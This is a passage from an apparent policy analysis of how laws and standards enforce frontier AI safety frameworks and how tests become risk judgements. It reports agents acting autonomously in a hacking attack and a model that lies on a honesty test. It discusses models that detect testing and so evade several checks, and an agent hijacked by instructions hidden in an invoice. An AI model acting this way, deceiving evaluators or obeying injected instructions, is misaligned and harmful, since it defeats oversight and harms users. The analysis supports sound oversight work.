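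California does not routinely inspect companies to see whether they follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation. But it exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, which limits what outsiders can check.

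The penalty is also small. The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the main duties cover. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The computing-power test creates another gap, because a developer that trains a dangerous model more efficiently could stay below 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definitions.

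New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but adds provisions on incident response and ownership disclosure, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's Attorney General can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The most important difference may be the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department might specify what an adequate framework contains, whereas California's Attorney General can only sue.

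### A presumption of compliance in the EU

The EU AI Act sets duties in general terms and lets companies choose how to show they meet them. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must start by assuming that it meets the duties the standard covers. For example, if a recruitment software company follows EN 18286, an authority that doubts its quality management has to show what is wrong, whereas a competitor using its own method would have to show that the method is adequate.

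An authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity, and following a quality management standard does not establish that the software is accurate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption, which depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal.

Following EN 18286 already creates a legal presumption of conformity for high-risk systems, but the recruitment company does not need a quality management system under the Act until December 2027.

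The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models, whatever their revenue, must assess and reduce systemic risks.

Until a harmonised standard covers these duties, providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that follow it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show the Commission that they have another adequate method. The Code's legal effect is somewhat weaker than a harmonised standard's, because under the Act only standards give providers a formal presumption of conformity.

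Signatories must write a safety and security framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. These documents give the Commission what it needs to start checking compliance. It could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

### Colorado's lost defence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies a legal advantage for following a named framework. It required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), deployers could demonstrate that care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. The Act also included an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the violation occurred.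 A company could use this defence if it found and corrected the violation itself and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

None of this took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Byte Back (2026) explains that the new law replaces the affirmative defence with a 60-day period for a company to correct a violation after the Attorney General notifies it. A company therefore gets the same chance to correct a violation whether or not it has followed NIST's framework.

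Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defences matters less than it appears to. The legislature also removed the duty of reasonable care, so companies have less to defend themselves against.

Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This defence is probably fairly easy to prepare, because NIST lets each company set its own risk tolerance.

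### Consumer protection and broken promises

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law specific to AI. Walker (2026) reported on 30 September, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, that the agency was investigating both companies. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House a day earlier, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

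The FTC followed with civil subpoenas, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October. The agency sought internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean either company broke the law. It is unclear whether the agency will compare the companies' conduct with their safety frameworks.

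The FTC could find it difficult to build a case from such a comparison. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, and few people read a safety framework before choosing a chatbot. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order first, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

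California has gone further by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law on its title page, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If this theory succeeds, a company could be liable for confident claims it makes elsewhere, even if its framework is cautiously worded.

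The case also illustrates how hard it is to check a company's conduct. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The state still has to prove this, but if an attorney general with subpoena power struggles to get a company's records, a customer is unlikely to get them.

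### Why a vague framework is safer to sign

SB 53 gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments. Two developers might each release a model after expert testers have spent 600 hours trying and failing to defeat its safeguards. If one developer's framework promised 1,000 hours of testing and the other's promised "sufficient" testing, only the first developer has clearly broken its framework. SaferAI's researchers marked companies down for phrases such as "we may consider", but those phrases are also the hardest to violate.

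OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 provided an early test. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the coding model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that its framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

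OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and had used indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear.

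OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and chosen the tests that showed the rule did not apply. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute resumed in July, after the Hugging Face attack. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models involved had operated independently for days, which seemed to remove OpenAI's earlier reason for leaving out the safeguards.

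A precise promise is much easier to check than a vague one. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay for the Midas Project, reports that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score was above it. SB 53 was not yet in force. Now that it is, a lawyer advising xAI would have good reason to suggest removing the number.

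Google's promise was more open to interpretation. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance" but does not define "material". Gallagher reports that an updated version of Google's Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That increase looks material to me. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones.

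Precise thresholds can also put pressure on the people who interpret the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a company with a firm threshold has a reason to doubt any result above it.

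Developers have an incentive to be vague, but SB 53's fines are probably too small to explain much of it. A large developer has more to lose from bad publicity, private lawsuits or a delayed release. Precise promises also have some commercial value, because a company can prove to a cautious customer that it kept them.

### How much the minimum contents help

Supporters of these laws can reply that companies aren't free to leave their frameworks empty. California legislators amended SB 53 to require that frameworks include capability thresholds, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A framework without these thresholds, like three of the twelve that METR examined, would now fall short if SB 53 covered its developer.

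SB 53 otherwise sets a low minimum for what a company's framework must contain. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so for outside assessment it would probably be enough to state that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful. The law does not name a test, set a maximum risk or specify when a company must pause. A company can loosen a threshold before releasing a model, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

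SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a company could avoid liability for its claim of compliance by showing that its reading of an ambiguous sentence in its framework was reasonable. It could still be liable for breaking the framework if a court read the sentence differently.

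The EU Code is more demanding. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises one of its measures as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk a signatory identifies. The signatory must also explain how these thresholds guide its decisions. A sample framework from METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, has separate sections on the effectiveness of safeguards and on when the developer expects to reach higher levels of risk. A promise of "sufficient" testing would be hard to fit into that structure.

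Signatories still choose their own thresholds, and they can set a measurable threshold too high. The Code is therefore likely to do more to prevent vague frameworks than weak ones, although the Commission can challenge a threshold it considers inadequate.

According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a good argument against writing technical limits into a statute, but someone other than the company could still set them. Gallagher gives the example of US financial accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Independent audits alone would not be enough, since a company could easily pass an audit against a framework that promised very little.

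The legal minimum may be low more because of politics than because of technical difficulty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. These laws may not last, because the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the recommendation included no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

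### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic keeps its legal commitments separate from its voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and others. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where this went beyond the law.

The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which have no row in the voluntary policy's table of thresholds. The two documents also use different scales of harm. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms on a global scale, whereas SB 53 uses it for certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A statement in the voluntary policy that catastrophic risk is low therefore doesn't mean that the risk is low by California's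 definition.

The voluntary policy is best read as a statement of what Anthropic intends to do. If the company misses a deadline for a Risk Report, California probably can't fine it for breaking its framework, because Anthropic has designated a different document as that framework. The state could still act if a Risk Report contained a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because the ban on such statements applies wherever a company makes them.

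When Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework, it said the law would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. That commitment was not in the compliance framework, but even if it had been, SB 53 would have required only that Anthropic disclose the change and give its reasons, which it did.

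The compliance framework is the better guide to what California can enforce, but Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. A customer who wants a promise they can legally rely on may find that the relevant one appears only in the voluntary policy.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate, because Anthropic would probably publish easier security goals if it could be fined for missing ambitious ones. The separation is also incomplete. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the information in Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to give governments.

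The main drawback is confusion about which promises have legal force, as in OpenAI's case. Nolan's February article described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, while her July article called the company's Preparedness Framework voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. Because that document builds on the Preparedness Framework, a court might have to decide how much of the older policy California can enforce.

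## How each kind of framework turns tests into a judgement of risk

A legal duty to follow a framework achieves little unless the framework gives its users a sound way to get from a test result to a decision. Users have to decide what to measure, what the result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm, which criterion to compare that risk with, and what to do next. Company frameworks are strongest on what to measure and what to do next, while standards are strongest on estimating the risk and comparing it with a criterion.

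### The steps between a test and a decision

These steps are short for the hospital's diagnostic model. If the model misses five cancers in 10,000 past scans, the hospital has measured almost exactly the harm it wants to avoid. Once it has checked that its future patients will resemble the past ones, it can compare the five missed cancers with its limit of two and decide not to use the model.

A test of hacking ability needs much more interpretation. Suppose a developer will accept one extra serious cyberattack in fifty years, or 0.02 a year. In its tests, 10% of moderately skilled people break into a simulated network without the model, and 20% do so with it. The developer estimates that 30 groups a year will try such an attack, and that one in ten attacks that work in the simulation would also work against real defenders. The model would then add 30 × (20% − 10%) × 1/10 = 0.3 attacks a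 year, fifteen times the limit. Filters that stop 95% of malicious use would reduce this to 0.015, which is within the limit. If an average attack costs £40 million, the filters would cut the expected extra loss from £12 million a year to £600,000.

Only the 10% and 20% come from the test. The other figures are judgements about attackers, defenders and filters, and they matter just as much. If the developer expected one group a year to try instead of 30, the same test result would be within the limit even without filters.

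| Step | Government guidance | Standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What to measure** | General outcomes; specific tests in a few documents | Mostly left to the organisation | Named dangerous capabilities |
| **Likelihood and severity** | Expected, with few methods | A defined step, with general techniques | Seldom stated |
| **Criterion** | The user's own risk tolerance | The organisation's own risk criteria | Capability thresholds |
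| **Action** | Mostly the user's choice | Treat the risk, then evaluate what remains | Named safeguards; a halt at some companies |

### The Oxford-led comparison

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards. They found that the companies' thresholds were linked to risk only implicitly. The companies typically described a dangerous capability and the safeguards it required, without explaining how likely the harm was or why they had set the threshold at that level.

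ISO/IEC 23894 is more helpful. It says that an organisation setting its risk criteria should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep its measurements consistent, and treat combinations of risks. Anthropic was one of the most explicit companies about its reasoning, but it explained only that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. That analogy helps with choosing precautions but doesn't give the probability of an accident.

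The missing link also makes thresholds hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the same tier meant the same level of risk in different areas. If one model reaches a company's second tier for cyberattacks and another reaches its second tier for biological weapons, the board can't assume the two deserve equal attention. The companies also seldom explained how they combined the results of several tests into one judgement.

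ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, prescribes no particular technique for analysing risk, and researchers have done little to test whether the techniques in IEC 31010 work for the most capable AI models. Companies have developed practices that the general standards lack. Some run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous capability and do a full assessment only if they find any. Some give a model extra tools during testing, so the result reflects what customers could build with it.

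Two ideas from the safety standards would be easy for companies to adopt. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for evaluating a risk both before and after applying safeguards. Microsoft did this, but few other companies described doing so. Under ISO 14971, a maker of medical devices can reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the two could affect hazards. AI developers often rely on results from comparable models, but it was unclear whether they evaluated the differences in this way. Such an evaluation would matter if, for example, a new model scored only slightly better than the last one but could also browse the web.

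The comparison covers only what companies published, and they may do more internally. SaferAI's low scores for risk analysis support the comparison's main finding, but SaferAI staff contributed to both studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic has since partly closed the gap, because its Risk Reports must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards.

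### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation uses tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability. Testers give the model tools and several attempts, then compare its scores with a level chosen in advance. Failure is most informative when the tasks are easier than the real thing, because a model that can't break into a simple test network probably can't break into a bank's network. Success is harder to interpret because tests leave out alert defenders and other real obstacles.

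It is therefore a serious problem when models start passing the hardest tests available. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

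By September, even more of the evidence came from the developer. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off.

Harder tests would help, but they can go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, for example, it would grow eightfold in a year, and tasks that take skilled people one working day would have to be replaced with tasks that take them eight.

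Anthropic tried to fill this gap with a staff survey. Models had passed most of its tests of autonomous work by the time of its February 2026 Risk Report, so it relied primarily on 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was weak evidence. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40%, which is far too high to support a claim that the risk is very low.

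Five employees at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with each of them. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had then counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's evidence could not establish that the risk was very low, but its conclusion was probably right. METR agreed with it because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

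### Uplift studies

A capability evaluation measures what the model can do by itself, while an uplift study measures how much the model helps a person. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. The difference between their results is the uplift.

The hacking example at the start of this section came from such a study. If each group had 100 people, the observed uplift of ten percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to twenty points. The estimated number of extra attacks a year would then range from about zero to 0.6, without accounting for filters or uncertainty in the developer's other estimates. With 30 people in each group, the same percentages would be compatible with the model making people worse at hacking. Small studies are therefore poor grounds for concluding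 that a model adds no risk.

Researchers also have to choose a baseline, which can greatly change the result. Suppose 10% of participants succeed with 2023 tools, and each year's new models raise the figure by four percentage points. After three years, a developer that compares its model with last year's finds an uplift of four points, while one that compares it with 2023 finds twelve. With year-on-year comparisons, the total uplift could pass any sensible limit without any single study showing a large increase. Anthropic partly avoids this problem in its threshold for novel weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

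Researchers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to carry out the most dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon, so participants instead write plans or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Assessors then have to judge how well success at the substitute predicts success at the real task, and that judgement can be more uncertain than the measurement of performance on the substitute.

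Records of real misuse can supplement these studies. In a September report on people who had abused its models, Anthropic (2026) described uplift as how much more harm these people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The report looked at the speed, scale and depth of their activities. Real cases avoid the artificial setting of a study, but investigators can only guess what the same attacker would have achieved without the model.

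NIST is working on common methods for evaluating uplift. On 24 November 2026, it asked for comments on the first public draft, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Shared methods would make it easier to compare developers' figures, but each developer, or a regulator, would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment is one way to turn test results into estimates of likelihood and severity. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate the probability of each step. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor's core.

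*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method for general-purpose AI systems. An assessor lists the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, then traces pathways from these features to harm in society and from harms back to the features. The assessor places the severity and likelihood of each harm in broad bands, such as a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

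In an invented example, an AI agent can operate valves at a water company. The assessor expects it to order a dangerous change between one and ten times a year. An employee misses 1% to 10% of these changes, and an automatic cut-off fails 0.1% to 1% of the time. Multiplying the three low figures gives one accident in 100,000 years, while the high figures give one in 100 years.

That range is very wide, but it is still enough for some decisions. A company that would accept one such accident in 50 years could go ahead, but one with a limit of one in 10,000 years could not yet tell whether the agent was safe enough. The second company would also know what to investigate. If it tested the cut-off and found that it failed at most once in 1,000 times, the worst case would improve to one accident in 1,000 years.

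Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Two filters that each miss one malicious request in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If the same trick fools both, they miss about one in 100. Attackers look for tricks that fool both, so assuming independence will make the system look much safer than it is.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI is harder to analyse than a reactor or a power grid. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a grid into generators, transformers and breakers. AI systems can also find and exploit ways of failing that their designers did not foresee. The researchers therefore recommend broad bands over precise figures.

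Critics of such estimates reasonably worry that a number based on guesswork will look more reliable than it is, especially for events that have never happened. But a developer that sets a capability threshold has already made a guess about risk, and writing it down lets others dispute it. The method is probably most useful for a specific system with known controls, like the water company's agent. For a model with millions of unknown users, it may be better at showing what the developer doesn't know than at producing a usable figure.

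### Safety cases

In a safety case, such as those Google DeepMind prepares for its critical capability levels, the developer breaks the claim that the risk is acceptable into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Unlike a probabilistic assessment, a safety case can rest partly on qualitative reasoning, though its evidence can include probability estimates.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August (2026) contains a detailed public example. Its section on misalignment (behaviour or goals that depart from what the developer intends) sets out eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient. A critic can therefore dispute a particular claim instead of the report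 as a whole.

Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of argument, including experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. Each by itself supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support the stronger claim if they are reasonably independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a test would catch the problem four times in five and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. Passing a second, equally good and independent test would reduce it to about 1%, but a test that misses the same cases as the first would leave it at 5%. A model that can tell when it is being tested could cause several tests to miss the same problem, and Anthropic lists this awareness among the limitations of its argument.

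A safety case can also fail because a factual premise is false. Anthropic had relied on filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this protection had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic assessed the remaining risk on the assumption that the safeguard was fully in place, and careful argument about the quality of the filters would not have revealed the gap. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for these weapons after discovering the gap, though only to "low".

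The developer writes the case for its own product, so a critical reader with access to the evidence needs to check that case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who saw only the written argument could find faulty reasoning, but would have had little chance of discovering that filters were switched off.

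### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's policy is one of the few company thresholds that include a number. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is plausibly a major reason.

Anthropic defines "double" as making as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would produce in two. In the company's example, a year of baseline progress triples both computing power and the efficiency with which algorithms use it, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Gains multiply from year to year, so two years of baseline progress give 9 × 9 = 81. A doubled pace therefore means a gain of about 81 in one year, not 18. More generally, progress at *k* times the baseline pace gives a yearly gain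 of 9 to the power *k*.

| Pace compared with baseline | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| **1** | 9 |
| **1.3** | 17 |
| **1.5** | 27 |
| **1.97** | 76 |
| **2** | 81 |
| **3** | 729 |

Readers could interpret version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as referring to either a doubling of the pace of progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity, which are different. Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1.

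To apply the threshold, the company must first estimate the current pace. Nobody can observe overall AI capability directly, so analysts use an index that combines many benchmark scores. The result depends on which models they include. Adding recent internal models to Anthropic's version of such an index raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

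It then needs a baseline, because the policy requires a doubling compared with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Small differences in the baseline can decide the outcome. If an index now rises by 30 points a year, that is double a baseline of 15 points but only 1.88 times a baseline of 16.

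The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish. An 81-fold gain in a year could come from 27 times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, in which case the company may just have bought more chips. It could also come from three times as much computing power and algorithms 27 times as efficient, which might be the work of AI researchers. Only the second case would clearly count, because algorithms ordinarily become three times as efficient each year, so a 27-fold improvement would be three years of progress in one.

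Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, follows this reasoning back to the researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments:

- pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra estimates that the necessary increase was four to nine times at first and is perhaps ten times now, because the easier discoveries have already been made. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally, but this is weak confirmation, since METR's own research suggests that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. The equal weights in the formula are also an assumption, and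 different weights would change the answer considerably.

Finally, the threshold depends on forecasts. It applies only if a continuing trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration, and it also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed.

### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic published the report on 14 August 2026, and it covers the period up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems. Writing code is only one part of research, so this share does not directly measure the pace of progress. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

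The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought it more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that means a yearly gain of about 76 against a threshold of 81. The uncertainty in any of the estimates is far larger than that difference, so "less than 2" was accurate but misleading.

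METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

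These conclusions are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, while the risk depends on the July models' capabilities and the safeguards around them. Faster research would lead to a catastrophe only if it produced a dangerous capability, someone misused that capability or a model acted harmfully by itself, and the safeguards failed. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the pace had doubled by July, and that the chance of a catastrophe from the July models was one in 1,000 if it had and one in 10,000 if it hadn't. The overall chance would be 0.4 × 1/1,000 + 0.6 × 1/10,000 = 0.00046, or about one in 2,200.

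These numbers are invented, and whether a one-in-2,200 chance of catastrophe is "low" depends on the criterion. Those odds would be unacceptable for a single flight in civil aviation. Anthropic's policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so METR and Anthropic could both call a risk "low" while having different probabilities in mind.

A faster pace matters mostly for later models. At the baseline in Anthropic's example, capabilities grow threefold in six months. At double the pace, they grow ninefold in six months, as much as they would in a year at the baseline. A Risk Report would then go out of date twice as fast, and a finding that the July models were safe enough would be a poor guide to the models of the following January.

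METR's wider study of the company supports concern about the trend. AP (2026) summarised it as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Brinsa notes that METR's judgement was limited to well-specified tasks, and Mowshowitz gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to a yearly gain of 17-fold to 729-fold. Cotra read the study as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

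Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern when the danger is a general acceleration of AI, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

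Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

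Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not noticed a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

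The required action is also less clear than the policy suggests. Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but its finding concerns the company's progress as a whole, and it has not said that any particular model has crossed. It could therefore meet the threshold and still argue that it does not yet have to get a review. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

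## What engineers and boards can do with each kind of framework

Few organisations will have to decide whether AI has doubled the pace of their research. A bank that lets an AI agent send payments faces a more ordinary decision, and it can count much of what it needs to know. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 can help the bank organise that decision, but neither sets the limit that decides it, so the bank has to set one and make sure its engineers and board both know it.

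### A payment agent in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. The agent makes 200,000 payments a month, including refunds and supplier invoices. One payment in 10,000 goes wrong, or 20 a month, and the bank loses an average of $400 on each mistake. The bank's expected loss from mistakes is 20 × $400 = $8,000 a month.

An attacker could also take over the agent, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice the agent reads. The bank estimates a 0.5% chance of this each month and a loss of $5 million if it happens, which adds 0.5% × $5 million = $25,000 a month to the expected loss. The chance of at least one takeover within a year is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%.

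Together, the two risks have an expected cost of $33,000 a month, or $396,000 a year, but the bank would rarely lose that amount in a year. In about sixteen years out of seventeen it would lose roughly $96,000 to mistakes, and in the remaining year it would lose more than $5 million. The bank can count mistaken payments, but the 0.5% monthly chance of a takeover is a judgement about attackers. If the true chance were 0.1% a month, takeovers would add $5,000 to the expected monthly loss, and if it were 2%, they would add $100,000.

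### Questions, roles and records

NIST's framework gives the bank questions to ask and roles to fill. As Saxton (2026) paraphrases them in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, two of the Govern subcategories call for documenting roles and lines of communication for AI risk, and for executives to take responsibility for decisions about it. The bank might make its head of payments responsible for mistakes and its head of security responsible for takeovers, and let the chief risk officer decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Under Map, staff would ask who else a mistake affects. They might find that a customer whose refund goes to a stranger waits three weeks for the money, a delay that the $400 figure doesn't include.

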